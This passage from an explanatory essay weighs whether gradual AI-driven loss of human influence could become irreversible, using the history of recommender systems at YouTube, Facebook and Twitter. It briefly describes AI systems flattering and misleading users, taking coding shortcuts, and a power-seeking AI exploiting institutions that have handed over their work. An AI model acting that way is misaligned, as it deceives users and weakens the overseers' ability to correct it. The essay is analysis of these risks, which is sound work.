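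Farming is the better example of a change that lasted without anyone seeking power. Clarke suggests it may have made people's lives worse than hunting and gathering. It spread because it produced more food, and it became hard to give up once people had lost the old skills. A similar process might make a bad use of AI hard to reverse, although people have since greatly improved farming without abandoning it.

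*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI doesn't meet that standard by itself, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. A hospital that relies on AI for diagnosis has not lost control if its doctors can still detect a decline in quality and switch suppliers. It is closer to losing control if the doctors can no longer diagnose patients, every supplier has the same fault, and the regulator relies on the suppliers' own figures.

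Gradual loss of influence may also matter because it makes a deliberate takeover easier. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors said this was a large part of the reason to study it. An AI that sought power would face less resistance from institutions that had already handed it most of their work. If so, the two threats are hard to separate, and the critic's condition could be met only after the damage that makes it dangerous has been done.

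### AI as the repairer

Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to Christiano's post, thought that the long, half-failed middle period in Christiano's story would be too unstable to last. People with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to make better-behaved AI and to reverse problems such as the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost all control.

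*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument in more detail. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, might work on alignment for years while humans gradually lost influence. If these systems were aligned enough to make some progress, their successors would be better aligned and would make more.

Existing products provide some evidence that imperfect AI can help repair AI, though the cases are small. A copy of Claude graded the answers when Anthropic trained newer models to flatter less, and AI monitors caught Composer's coding shortcuts.

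In these cases, people could also recognise a repair once they had it. It is harder to judge whether a plan for aligning a much more capable system will work, and approval fails on this kind of task. Christiano later gave a more mundane reason why repair might fail. People may spend too little on it, or spend badly, until they have only a few years left.

Shulman's argument also assumes that people who know how to fix a problem will want to. The history of social media is a good test of that assumption.

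### What happened with recommender systems

Recommender systems have been optimising user behaviour across whole populations for well over a decade. In its early years, YouTube favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, recalled in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%, and that the company accepted the loss because it expected viewers to get more value.

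But people can watch for an hour and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos out of five stars, and counting time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued". Few viewers answer these surveys, so a model predicts what the others would have said. YouTube had moved from measuring a reaction to measuring a later behaviour, and then to measuring a judgment people make after watching. The last step resembles the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested, with a reward model predicting the missing ratings.

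Each proxy corrected an obvious fault in the one before it, but none could catch a false video that viewers were glad to have watched. In January 2019, after years of pressure from journalists and politicians, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting bogus cures. It used human evaluators to help identify them. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. This correction depended on judging the videos' content instead of adding another measure of what users liked.

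Facebook's experience was less encouraging. In January 2018 it changed its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and shares among friends, over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said people would probably spend less time on the site but that the time would be better for them. According to internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, staff found that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and political parties in Europe complained that it had pushed them to post more negative messages.

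The *Washington Post* reported that from 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and were no less active. The fix took about three years, even though it did the company little harm.

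Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the effect of engagement ranking in an outside audit of Twitter in early 2023. They asked about 800 users to assess tweets that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and tweets they would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets. When the team re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but the feed may have become more of an echo chamber because users tended to rate the other side's tweets lower.

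This record supports the early steps of Christiano's argument. Proxies diverged from what people wanted, and companies patched them, sometimes by adding another flawed proxy. But the record does not show that correction stopped working, since staff, journalists and academics could all identify the faults, and the companies could change the ranking whenever they chose. Facebook's delay came more from its priorities than from ignorance, so an AI adviser that explained the problem would have told staff what they already knew. This counts against Shulman's expectation of a quick reversal.

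A recommender is also a limited model of an AI economy because it chooses among things people have made and can't lobby a government, though its owner can. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when lawmakers were considering new rules. Christiano himself has doubted that the news feed steers society toward polarisation in any meaningful sense, and compared the idea to saying that a toaster steers the world toward toast. He considered A/B testing closer to the danger, since a company that tested effects over more users and longer periods would select for whatever changed society in the measured direction.

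### From a withdrawn update to an economy

Five assumptions connect a flattering chatbot to a failure that people can't reverse. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Assumption | Evidence in favour | Reason for doubt | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm goes undetected | Shoppers rated a misleading chatbot as highly as an honest one until they saw the results | Staff, journalists and auditors found the known faults | Strong for users; weak for society as a whole |
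| There is no easy rollback | Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding anger | OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day | Weak for a model; moderate for a business practice |
| Many actors pursue similar proxies | Rival platforms all optimised for engagement | Leading AI models differ widely in how often they cheat | Moderate |
| Society depends on the systems | Cancer specialists lost some expertise after a year of using AI | People can depend on a system and still change it | Moderate for skills; weak for whole institutions |
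| Overseers grow too weak to intervene | Companies lobby their regulators; misled users may approve of being misled | Courts, the press and rival companies remain independent | Weak |

The first grade needs a caveat because the known cases make detection look more reliable than it is. Harm that nobody detected would not appear in any record. The shopping experiment avoids this problem because Liang and colleagues calculated each customer's benefit independently of the ratings, but few real products have such a measure.

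How easy a rollback is depends on what has to change. A company can restore an old model overnight if it has kept a copy, but a practice that brings in revenue is harder to abandon. This persistence fits Ought's claim that outcome optimisation is hard to leave, though at Facebook money explains it better than any technical obstacle. If thousands of firms had let staff go and rebuilt their operations around one kind of AI, they would still be without those staff after restoring an old version.

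Having many actors can help or hurt. Users can switch to a rival's more honest product, but competition rewards honesty only where they can see it. In the simulated contests in *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, a truthful competitor had no way to expose a false claim.

If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, because relying on AI makes it harder to roll back, and overseers have no reason to act on harm they haven't detected. In a society where three of the assumptions held, the other two would probably be more likely to hold as well, so multiplying the probabilities underestimates the chance of a spreading failure.

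The assumption with the least direct evidence is that overseers would be weakened, which would also do the most to make a harmful mistake permanent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how user approval itself might cause this. In its scenario, companies sell assistants that subtly flatter people, and customers come to prefer assistants that play down long-term risks. Truthful assistants remain on sale, but their warnings offend the people who chose the others. Fewer companies then invest in truthfulness, because fewer customers ask for it. Some of this has already happened, since users have approved of flattery and of conversations that misled them. But OpenAI withdrew its flattering model despite that approval, and nobody has yet shown that assistants can make voters or regulators stop wanting the truth about AI.
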